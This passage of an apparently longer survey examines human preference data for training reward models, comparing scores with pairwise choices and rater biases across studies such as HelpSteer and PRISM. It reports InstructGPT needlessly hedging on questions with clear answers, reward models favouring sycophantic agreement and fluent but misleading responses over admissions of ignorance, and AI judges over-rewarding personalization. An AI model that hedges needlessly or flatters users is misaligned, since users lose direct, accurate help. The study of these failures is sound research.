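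The team ran the same test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 42,000 pairs. One judge used both formats, so differences between people can't explain a mismatch. The formats still matched only 42% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor judge of pairs. The team asked it about each pair twice, once with the responses in each order, and its answer changed for 47% of pairs, which the team recorded as ties.

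Some mismatches do seem to arise because raters judge different things in each format. For 50 requests, Bansal and colleagues had raters explain their answers. One request was for a fill-in-the-blank question on the word "peeling" that was 15 to 30 words long and named two people once each. Neither response contained a blank. The scorers gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, with notes listing the rules it broke. Two of the three choosers still preferred the second response. One wrote that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and that the first was "kind of boring in comparison". The scorers checked each response against the instructions, while these choosers compared two failed responses and picked the more entertaining one.

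### The same raters for both formats

NVIDIA's data look very different. After scoring both responses in a HelpSteer2 pair, the same rater marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked both as invalid. Raters could not choose a tie, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later published these preferences.

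The team coded the preferences from −3 to 3 and filtered them as it had filtered the scores, which removed about 10% of pairs. For each remaining pair, it averaged the three closest preferences and rounded the result. It excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero from training, which left 7,118 pairs.

The preference and the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90. When the preference was "much better", the helpfulness scores differed by three or four points 93.4% of the time. When it was "slightly better", they most often differed by one point.

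Even among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% had a preferred response. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing between two responses distinguishes them more finely than a five-point scale does, since both can deserve a 3 while one is still preferable. That is probably right, but part of the figure may come from the instruction to prefer the shorter response when raters saw no other difference. Three raters who followed that rule would record the same preference even if none of them thought either response served the user better.

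The published figures can be used to estimate a rough match rate to compare with the 40.6%. About 27% of NVIDIA's pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and this group includes the roughly 12% of all pairs where the scores were equal but one response was still preferred. In another 7% of pairs, the scores differed but the preferences averaged out to zero. Scores and preferences can therefore match in at most about 80% of pairs. Any pairs where they favored opposite responses would lower the rate further, but with a correlation of 0.90 there can be only a few of those.

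Raters agreed much less than that correlation might suggest. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes big disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Preferences included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.489 |
| The three closest per pair, without the pairs that still disagreed widely | 0.843 |
| The same, without the pairs that averaged to zero | 0.878 |

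Most of this rise comes from the selection, as it did for the HelpSteer2 scores. The first row is the better guide to how often two raters agree on a pair. Wang and colleagues also note that 0.878 is higher than the 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. But those scores still included the close pairs, which are the hardest to agree on, so 0.843 is the fairer number to compare with 0.791.

### Why the two studies found different things

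| | Bansal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who scored and who chose | Two separate groups | The same people |
| What a scorer saw | One response | Both responses |
| Tie option when choosing | Yes | No |
| Pairs on which raters disagreed widely | Kept | Dropped |
| Responses in a pair | From one small model | From different sources |
| Pairs where scores and choices match | 40.6% | At most about 80% |

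Almost every row increases the disagreement between scores and pairwise choices. When a different group of raters uses each format, any difference in taste or care between the groups looks like a difference between formats. Two responses from one small model also tend to be close in quality, so the preferred one can easily change.

NVIDIA's design, by contrast, inflates agreement. A rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 won't prefer the second, partly because it would look careless. Raters also saw both responses while scoring, so their scores already contained a comparison. The 0.90 therefore shows how well scores and choices agree when one person gives both in one sitting. It is little evidence of how well they agree when a rater scores a response without having seen the alternative.

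Neither team had the same people score responses alone and then choose between them some weeks later, which would separate these effects. Bansal and colleagues came closest with a third format, in which raters scored two responses on the same screen, using the same scale as in the separate scoring. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by the separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. But the team did not have anyone repeat the separate scoring, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from seeing the other response and how much from noise in the scores.

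### One at a time or side by side

Psychologists call judging options together joint evaluation and judging each alone separate evaluation. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one. Students who saw only one offered more if it was the new-looking one, although this difference was only borderline significant. Everyone answered in dollars, so a difference in response scales can't explain the reversal.

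Hsee argues that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while someone who sees both notices that one has twice as many entries.

If this is right, people who know what counts as a good value should not reverse their preferences. Hsee tested that with two CD players. One had less distortion in its sound and held 5 discs, and the other had more distortion and held 20. Half of the 202 students also learned the range of distortion among players on the market. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

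| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, range unknown | $228 | $204 |
| One at a time, range unknown | $212 | $256 |
| Side by side, range known | $222 | $186 |
| One at a time, range known | $222 | $177 |

The reversal appears only in the first two rows. Once students knew the range, they preferred the better sound whether or not they saw both players.

Knowing the range of possible values matters especially for scores. In another experiment, 294 students rated a college applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an invented exam. Students who were told nothing about the exam gave an average rating of 5.1 to an applicant who scored 1,100 and 5.8 to one who scored 1,400. When students knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. A rater who has seen few responses from a model is like the students who knew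 nothing about the exam. They don't know what a good response to this kind of request looks like, so their scores will bunch in the middle however different the responses are.

In the example of the shortened emails, a rater who sees only B can tell that it is tidy, but will notice the missing deadline only by checking the original email. A rater who reads both responses sees the deadline in A, which is longer. B could easily score higher than A when different people score them alone, and still lose to A in a direct choice.

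Side-by-side judgment was clearly better in an experiment by Hsee (1998) with dinnerware. People who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones added, although the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger.

But a comparison can also mislead. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found in four studies that people average the parts of something they see alone and add them up when they compare. A mildly good extra therefore makes an excellent item seem worse on its own but better in a comparison. If a response answers a question perfectly and then adds three mediocre tips, a scorer may mark it down for the tips, while someone choosing between it and the bare answer may count them as a bonus. The user will normally see only one response, so the scorer's situation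 is closer to the user's.

If people reward extras when choosing between two responses, they should favor longer ones. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of this, as chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. However, they had capped responses at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which left little room for padding.

Hsee designed these pairs of options to contain a trade-off between a quality that is easy to judge on its own and one that is hard to judge. The experiments show that reversals happen and why, but not how often two ordinary chatbot responses involve such a trade-off. People who score many items in a row also remember the earlier ones, which is why Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. Each scorer in the Mechanical Turk study judged about 300 responses on average, so after the first dozen they would have had some idea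 of the range.

### Averaging assumes equal steps

Averaging scores can mislead even when a careful rater knows the range of responses, because an average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose one assistant always gets a 3, while another gets a 5 half the time and a 2 the other half. The second has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But the rater may see a 2 as a failure and a 3 as something the user can work with, so the step between them matters most. If scores of 1 to 5 are worth 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8 to this rater, the first assistant averages 6 and the second only 4.5.

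*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) analyzes this disagreement using the economic theory of utility, where utility is the benefit a person gets from an outcome. It cites a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales to evaluate generated text. Of these, 31 treated the steps between ratings as equal, and one gave a reason for doing so.

They also proved that averages can reverse a preference even when the steps are equal, because rounding to whole numbers loses some information about quality. Suppose the rater rounds up, so any quality above 3 and up to 4 scores 4. An assistant whose responses all have a quality of 3.1 scores 4 every time. Another assistant alternates between qualities of 3.0 and 4.0, so it scores 3 and 4 and averages 3.5. The second assistant is better on average, by 3.5 to 3.1, but the scores favor the first by 4 to 3.5. Such a reversal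 can happen only when the true averages are within one point of each other, as they usually are when a developer compares a new version of an assistant with the last one.

*SoliReward* (2025) describes scores for AI-generated videos as noisy when a video falls between two categories, and forced choices as noisy when the two videos are similar in quality. Finer categories don't remove the first problem, because some videos still fall between them.

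Raters also differ from one another. A common remedy is z-scoring, which subtracts each rater's average score and divides by how widely that rater's scores spread. This corrects for a rater who is strict about everything or who uses only the middle of the scale, but not for unequal steps between scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend an earlier result in economics to show that averaging across people requires raters to agree on the best and worst possible responses and give them the same two values. Translators can do this if they have a correct and an incorrect translation for reference. For an open request such as "write me a birthday poem", there are many different good poems, and nobody can supply the best possible one.

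Even specialists can use the same scale very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares experts who judged aesthetic quality by scoring and by choosing. On a five-point scale, the average score per expert ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the very ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The rankings implied by each expert's choices had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group consensus, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The advantage for choices is smaller than the variation in raw scores would suggest, because much of that variation disappears once each expert's scores are converted to a ranking.

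Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested averaged scores in practice. Ninety raters read stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people, five from each source, and scored them from 1 to 5. Based on earlier work, the researchers expected each size to beat the next smaller one (three results), people to beat the smallest model, and people to roughly tie with the largest. The averaged scores matched only two of these five expected results, and human writers scored significantly below the largest model. The same raters also estimated the chance that one writer was better than another, and those estimates matched all five.

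The scores were less wrong than the count implies, because they favored the bigger model in all three comparisons of size, though two of the gaps were too small to be significant. In the winning method, raters judge a whole system after reading several samples, so it helps to compare finished assistants but gives no label for a single response.

Scores with these defects still carry some information, as Wang and Shah's theorem on badly calibrated raters showed.

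### Training on scores or on choices

A regression reward model, which predicts the rater's score directly, has this loss for one response:

loss = (predicted score − rater's score)²

This loss is smallest when the model predicts the average score for responses of that kind. If half the raters give a response a 5 and half give it a 3, the model learns 4, as if everyone had given it a 4. Training this way therefore assumes that the steps between scores are equal. But the model's scores mean the same thing for every prompt if the raters' scores did. A 4 for a poem and a 4 for an email both mean "perfectly helpful" on NVIDIA's scale, whereas a Bradley-Terry model's scores have an unknown zero point for each prompt. A regression model can also learn from two responses with equal scores, which plain Bradley-Terry training leaves out.

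Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices between two responses. They had too few human judgments for this, so they used 24,600 scores and 46,500 choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Alpaca then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. Human raters compared each pick with a response from DaVinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model of the time.

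When people judged by choosing between two responses, Alpaca won 33.9% of the comparisons on its own, 39.2% with a reward model trained on scores, and 45.1% with one trained on choices. The advantage of training on choices disappeared when people scored each response separately.

| Reward model trained on | Gain in win rate, judged by choices | Gain in win rate, judged by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
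| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

With 553 requests, chance could easily move the difference between two win rates by about three points. The 5.9-point lead under choices is suggestive, but the 0.7-point deficit under scores is well within chance. The team found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. In one of those tests, they converted the scores into pairs and trained both reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model trained on choices won 47.3% to 45% when the judge chose, and lost 42% to 46% when the judge scored, so the pattern comes from the data, not the loss. A developer who collects choices for training and then evaluates the assistant with choices will probably overstate the benefit of training on choices.

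The NVIDIA comparison was better controlled because the same people had scored and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5% |
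| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7% |
| Scaled, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7% |
| The same, extrapolated | 94.1% |

The scaled version weights the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. The plain version, which ignores strength, scored 1.5 points below regression, and the scaled version closed nearly all of that gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses everything the raters recorded. The margin version also uses strength but did no better than the plain version here, although it had helped slightly on Meta's data.

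Training on scores first and choices second worked best. Scores may give the model a rough estimate of quality, which the choices then refine, especially for pairs with equal scores. This worked only with the scaled loss. Training the regression model further with the plain or margin loss did not improve it. The last row uses extrapolation, which multiplies the change in the network's weights between the regression model and the final one by 1.52. The team found 1.52 by trying many values, so some of the last 0.4 points may be luck.

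All these gaps are small. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, and chance typically moves a score near 93% by about half a point. The choice of base model mattered more. NVIDIA's earlier regression model, which started from Llama 3, got 88.8%, while the version that started from Llama 3.1 got 92.4% after training on the same HelpSteer2 scores.

The two kinds of reward model also suit different jobs. A regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, so the same threshold would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning, where accuracy matters most and the assistant only needs to find the better responses to each prompt.

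### What followed the 2024 comparison

NVIDIA's next preference data set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used graded choices. It has 40,476 pairs and drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters for science and programming prompts needed a relevant degree or work experience. The reward models use the scaled loss.

The same paper calls RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models. The top scores had passed 95%, and formatting revealed the right answer in some of the test pairs. In some mathematics questions, only the right response put its result in a box. That weakens the 2024 result, because gaps of a point or so on such a test may reflect which model picked up the formatting habits. On RM-Bench, a harder test, the best conventional reward model trained on the new data scored 82.4%, and a model trained on the HelpSteer2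 preferences scored 77.3%. Wang and colleagues did not include a regression model, so they did not repeat the comparison between scores and choices.

Graded choices, in which raters also say how much better one response is, have a scale problem too. Raters from one vendor mostly answered that one response was "better". Raters from a second vendor, who judged responses to prompts in languages other than English, more often answered "slightly better". The vendors may have trained people differently, or the second set of prompts may have been easier, so that the responses were closer in quality. Nobody can tell from the labels which explanation is right, just as nobody can tell from low scores whether the scorer was strict or the responses were bad.

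Newer reward models can learn from choices between two responses and still give each response an absolute score. A generative reward model writes a critique of a response and then scores it. Wang and colleagues trained one on the HelpSteer3 preferences, and it reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, or 85.5% when they averaged 32 scores for each response. It needs over 100 times as much computation per judgment as a conventional reward model, which is too much for most reinforcement learning.

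Models show the same gap between formats as people do. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, tested a model that could either score one attempt at a task or compare two. Its comparisons correlated at 0.55 with human preference ratings, and its scores at 0.42. Every other model in the study also did better when comparing.

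## Whose intent does an answer express, and what can it not say?

When a rater clicks "A is better", they may be judging which response did what the user wanted, which one they like more, or which one the guidelines favor. The training data look the same in all three cases.

Of the two better versions of the shortened email, A keeps everything that matters and B drops the deadline. If the user had already told everyone the deadline in person and wanted the shortest message possible, B would serve the user better. A rater who can't know this, and whose instructions stress keeping important facts, would pick A, while a rater who just likes short emails would pick B and agree with the user by luck.

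Task wording influences which question raters answer. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters read a description of an invented person and then compared responses to coding prompts. They were instructed to pick the response that served this person better, not to judge correctness, so a response with a bug could win. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked raters of programming prompts to check that the code had enough comments and followed established style. Padmakumar and colleagues had raters estimate other people's preferences instead of giving their own. A developer who pools such data treats these answers as the same kind of judgment.

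Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists as an open question whether raters follow instructions or their own values. Instructions probably have some effect. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying that there was no single answer and listing several, even when one was fairly clearly right. They suspect this happened partly because they told raters to reward responses that admit uncertainty. If so, raters who followed their instructions helped train the model to hedge when users had not asked it to.

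Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" in an instruction may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Asking each rater the same question twice won't reveal these different interpretations, because each rater answers consistently. Their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, although a clearer question might remove it.

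### Strangers' prompts and invented ones

Projects differ in whose aim the rater is judging and in how much reason the rater has to be careful.

| Who judges | Whose aim it is | Reason to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Hired rater, someone else's prompt (most of InstructGPT, HelpSteer) | A stranger's, which the rater has to infer | Pay and quality checks |
| Hired rater, own prompt (Anthropic, Llama 2) | The rater's, invented for the job | Pay and quality checks |
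| Study participant, own prompt (PRISM) | The participant's, partly steered by the study | Pay |
| User of a live product | The user's own | Little |

InstructGPT's raters often had little information about what the user wanted. Half of the prompts for the reward model had 64 tokens or fewer, and a quarter had 20 or fewer. Raters marked about 8% as ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged that what a user intended could differ from what a rater inferred from the prompt alone. It also stopped asking raters whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering took too much speculation about how people would use the response.

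NVIDIA's raters for HelpSteer3 also judged strangers' conversations, but they could not see all of the original replies. To avoid using text from ChatGPT, NVIDIA had replaced the assistant's earlier replies with new ones from other models. A user who wrote "no, shorter than that" was reacting to the original reply, while the rater saw a replacement that might already have been short.

It is hard to say how much onlookers miss, because the closest evidence comes from a different task. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions writers reported for their own texts with the emotions other people and AI models read into them. The onlookers often got them wrong. AI models almost always did better than the human onlookers, and people did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. The purpose of a request is probably easier to infer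 than the writer's mood, so raters may judge intent more accurately than these onlookers judged emotions.

Raters for Anthropic and Llama 2 wrote their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess the intent, but they had usually invented it for the job. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times moved toward esoteric requests. A rater who invents an email to shorten will never send it, so a bad edit has no consequences.

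This may be why Anthropic's raters often preferred answers with dead links, as the section on noise described. Anthropic had told them to reward only helpful and honest responses, but it did not expect them to check many facts. Someone who needed the web page would have clicked the link. This explanation is a guess, since nobody compared the same raters on real and invented requests. NVIDIA later encouraged its raters to check claims on the internet, which makes up for some of the care they would take if they needed the answer themselves.

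### People judging answers to their own questions

Users of a live product know what they wanted, and ChatGPT sometimes asks them to choose between two responses. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users the best judges of answers to their own questions but note that nothing obliges them to choose carefully. The usual checks for careless choices don't work. A company can't slip in questions with known answers, because users decide what to ask, and it can't make anyone judge the same pair twice.

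Cai and Li propose a check that uses only the choices. The two responses come from different models, one known to be stronger. Each user has an attentiveness between 0 and 1:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (p − 1/2)

Suppose a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model 70% of the time. A user who clicks at random would pick it 50% of the time, and a half-attentive user 60%. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from their history and keep only the choices of attentive users. They report that this filtering helped when they trained a model on the remaining data.

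The method needs outside information about p, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with p at 60%, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with p at 100%. Cai and Li therefore assume that p is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts estimate it from a few dozen prompts. Which users count as attentive would then depend on the experts' taste. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's plainer replies would look careless, and the filter would remove the kind of information that makes users worth asking. The method also needs many choices from each person. With p at 70%, an attentive user would pick the stronger model about 21 times in 30 and a random clicker about 15 times, and either count typically varies by two or three by chance.

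Researchers can also pay people to ask their own questions and judge the answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, surveyed 1,500 people in late 2023, and 1,396 of them then talked with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. They had no guidelines about what makes a response good, so PRISM measures what each person liked. Participants chose their aims only in part, because the study asked for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial.

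People also didn't seem to choose by the standards they had stated beforehand. In the survey, participants gave factual, fluent and helpful responses average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. After each conversation, they said how much such qualities had mattered in choosing their favorite response, and these answers correlated only weakly with their survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain part of the weak correlation.

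*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most recent evidence on real requests. Participants collected recent queries from their own ChatGPT histories and notes about themselves. For each query, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote two responses, one with nine of the person's notes and one without. Each participant judged up to 15 pairs, which an AI model had picked because the notes made a large difference. After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained.

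The researchers then tested whether AI judges could predict the participants' choices from the query, the notes and both responses. On the pairs where a participant had marked one response "much better", an AI model asked directly was right 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both were close to the score from always guessing the more common answer. A model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%, so judges can learn something about what users want, but they did not get it from the query and notes alone. The study didn't ask human strangers to judge the same pairs, which would have shown how much a hired rater misses.

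### When both responses fail

Suppose a rater sees only responses C and D. C gives advice on writing short emails, and D returns the email almost unchanged. The question the rater is asked determines what they can record.

| Question | Likely answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | C | That both failed |
| Which is better, and by how much? | C, slightly | That both failed |
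| Which is better, or are they about the same? | About the same | Whether both were good or both bad |
| Which is better, or is neither valid? | Neither | Which was less bad |
| Thumbs up or down for each? | Down for both | Which was less bad |
| Score from 1 to 5 for each? | C: 2, D: 1 | Little, if raters share a scale |

A tie option doesn't help, because raters would also call two excellent responses "about the same".

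Rankings and pairwise choices don't record whether a response met the user's intent. This often does little harm, because reinforcement learning mainly has to find the better responses to each prompt. If raters prefer A to C, the reward model gives A the higher score and the assistant learns to write A, even though nobody recorded C as a failure. The omission matters when all the responses are bad, which probably happens most often on the hardest prompts. The reward model then has no example of a good response to the prompt and can only score the least bad one highest.

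Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA let raters mark a pair "neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. They left out a tie option to keep raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences.

For the HelpSteer2 preferences, NVIDIA discarded individual "neither" answers. For HelpSteer3, it discarded the whole pair if any of its three to five raters chose "neither". If each rater had a 10% chance of calling a borderline pair invalid, this rule would remove 27% of such pairs with three raters and 41% with five. Deleting these answers keeps C from counting as a winner, but it also gives the reward model no evidence that C is bad and shifts the data toward prompts that the models can already handle. A developer could use the answers instead. In the combined model of Fageot and colleagues, which compares each rated response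 with an imaginary neutral item, a "neither" answer could count as a loss to that item for both C and D.

InstructGPT's raters answered a more specific question, whether each response failed to follow the correct instruction. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT failed less often than GPT-3. Raters also judged whether the response satisfied any constraint in the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs. These two questions would separate C from D. C does a different task from the one the user set, while D arguably attempts the right task but misses the one requirement, that the email be shorter. OpenAI seems to have used these labels only for evaluation, but a developer could also use them in training, for example by dropping every pair whose winner failed to follow the instruction.

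### Thumbs up, thumbs down and KTO

Many products collect thumbs up or down, but DPO can't train on these ratings directly because it needs pairs of responses to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most feedback in practice doesn't come in pairs, since a user sees one response and clicks one button.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, trains an assistant on such clicks without a reward model. *SLIME* (2026) gives its loss, which looks like this without the constants that a developer can adjust:

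- thumbs up: loss = 1 − logistic(r − z)
- thumbs down: loss = logistic(r − z)

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began, and z is a baseline that reflects how far the assistant has moved overall. Suppose z is 0. At the start r is also 0, so a response with a thumbs down has a loss of 0.5. Once the response has become 20 times less likely, r is −3 and the loss is 0.05. The push to make it rarer is then less than a fifth as strong as at the start, so training has little further effect on responses that the assistant has nearly stopped giving.

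When both C and D get a thumbs down, KTO makes both less likely and shifts that probability to other responses, which may include A. Training on the pair "C over D" only requires C to become more likely relative to D.

The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, a thumbs up and a thumbs down have equal weight by default, so the method reflects loss aversion only if the developer gives a thumbs down more weight. The weights have a more practical use when one kind of click is much rarer than the other.

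*KTO* (2024), which introduced the method, found that it matched or beat DPO at every model size tested, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the researchers made the single labels from pairs, marking every preferred response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which they called a naive assumption. This would label C desirable for having beaten D, a mistake that a real thumbs down avoids. The result shows that KTO can learn from single labels, but not how much real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would add.

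Real users apply their own thresholds when they click, so one person gives B a thumbs up for its brevity and another gives it a thumbs down for leaving out the deadline. Many people probably click nothing, and a user who gets D may repeat the request instead. Lambert lists thumbs and KTO among the alternatives to pairwise choices that he says developers do not often use extensively.

### What choices reward by accident

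InstructGPT's hedging may have come from an instruction. Raters can also reward habits that no instruction mentions, such as citing web pages that don't exist.

The easiest rater habit to measure is favoring a response because of its position on the screen. Raters of the HelpSteer2 pairs preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written the second response more often, or that the response read last may have made a stronger impression. The lean was much smaller in HelpSteer3 in 2025, where the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). Programming prompts averaged −0.128. This lean toward the first response is small, but with 8,857 pairs it is too large to be chance.

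A fluent answer can win a comparison even when it is misleading. Anthropic's reward model was confidently wrong on three comparisons in a test that the company's researchers wrote, including the election question from the section on Bradley-Terry. In all three, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated response that contained misleading information to one that admitted ignorance. Raters had not judged text like the election answer, so they may not have made the same mistake.

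Length is another likely influence. PRISM's researchers told every model to respond in 50 words or fewer, partly so that longer answers would not win for being long. This makes length less of a factor in the ratings, but it also leaves little evidence about how people judge the longer responses that assistants usually write.

Agreement with the user is harder to isolate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had GPT-4 label pairs of responses for 24 features, including explicit and implicit agreement with the user, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. The estimates for the two kinds of agreement were strongly negatively correlated, so their combined effect could be estimated more precisely than either effect alone, and the researchers warn that the individual figures may be unreliable. A response that says "you're right" usually also takes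 the user's view, so few pairs differ in only one kind of agreement.

Personalization is a current case where AI judges reward something that users don't. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave models one of three instructions for using notes about the user.

| Instruction for using notes | Users preferred the response with notes | Users preferred the one without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
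| Only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Users liked the responses less as the models used more personal information. The AI judges picked the personalized response much more often than users did, so an assistant trained on those judges would probably mention a user's job and hobbies more than the user wants. The effect would be smaller on ordinary queries because the researchers had selected pairs where the notes changed the response a lot.

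### Preferences that the question helps to create

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on psychology and survey research to question this section's assumption so far that the rater has a preference, which the click may misreport. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described preferences as constructed. On this view, people build an answer when asked, from whatever considerations occur to them, because they don't have a complete ordering of everything they might be asked about. That would explain why people choose one option and then give the other a higher rating, and why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different decisions about the same treatment.

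A rater's choice between emails A and B may depend on whether they think first of the deadline or the length. Asking "which would you rather read?" might draw attention to length, and "which would you rather send?" to the missing deadline, so a rater could answer the two questions differently without either answer being false.

Some people may have no preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same survey questions months apart, their answers on some political issues were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and say people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

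Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 20% had ratings at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these pairs, the two exchanges were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 identical pairs as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

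That classification is weaker than it looks because it separates the two categories mainly by content. A greeting counts as a non-attitude because nobody could have a real opinion about it, so the finding that inconsistent ratings of generic content were all non-attitudes is nearly true by definition. The greeting's three scores may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM showed several models' responses together, so raters may have been comparing them, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score beside warmer ones.

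Wording also changed the answers in a second data set, PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

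The main reply is that many judgments of AI responses are easier than these. Nobody needs to construct a preference for A over D, for example. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract survey question. They worry more about judgments about political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value.

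The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* supports the same conclusion. Ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% for pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". With so few pairs, that difference could be chance. A change to "about the same" counted as a change of mind. Such ties were 18% of the main answers, so someone who answered at random with the same share of ties would have repeated a choice only about 41% of the time.

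This test also separates a rater's own inconsistency from disagreement between people, which the agreement rates from OpenAI and Anthropic could not do. These participants agreed with themselves about as often as InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other, so much of the apparent disagreement between raters may be individual inconsistency, though the two groups judged different responses. The participants' inconsistency does not fully account for the AI judges' errors, because by the formula from the section on noise, repeating 73.9% of choices corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%, well above the judges' 60%.

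Another reply is that Bradley-Terry training already turns wavering into a modest score gap, which fairly describes a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right for constructed preferences, but object that it fails when the rater has no preference or when the answer depends on the wording or order of presentation.

When raters with no preference guess evenly between two responses, they waste only their time, because the resulting gap of about zero is correct. On a slider, the same raters give scores like 10, 50 and 100, which add noise to the averages. Wording is a worse problem in both formats, because it can push all raters the same way, and more data won't remove that error.

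Ghafouri and colleagues offer evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If most of the prompts were harmful, though, careless answers alone would lower the average, since a rating near 100 has more room to fall than to rise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

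They recommend asking raters a small share of the questions twice, sometimes in different words. The three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 75 of the study's 1,047 judgments.
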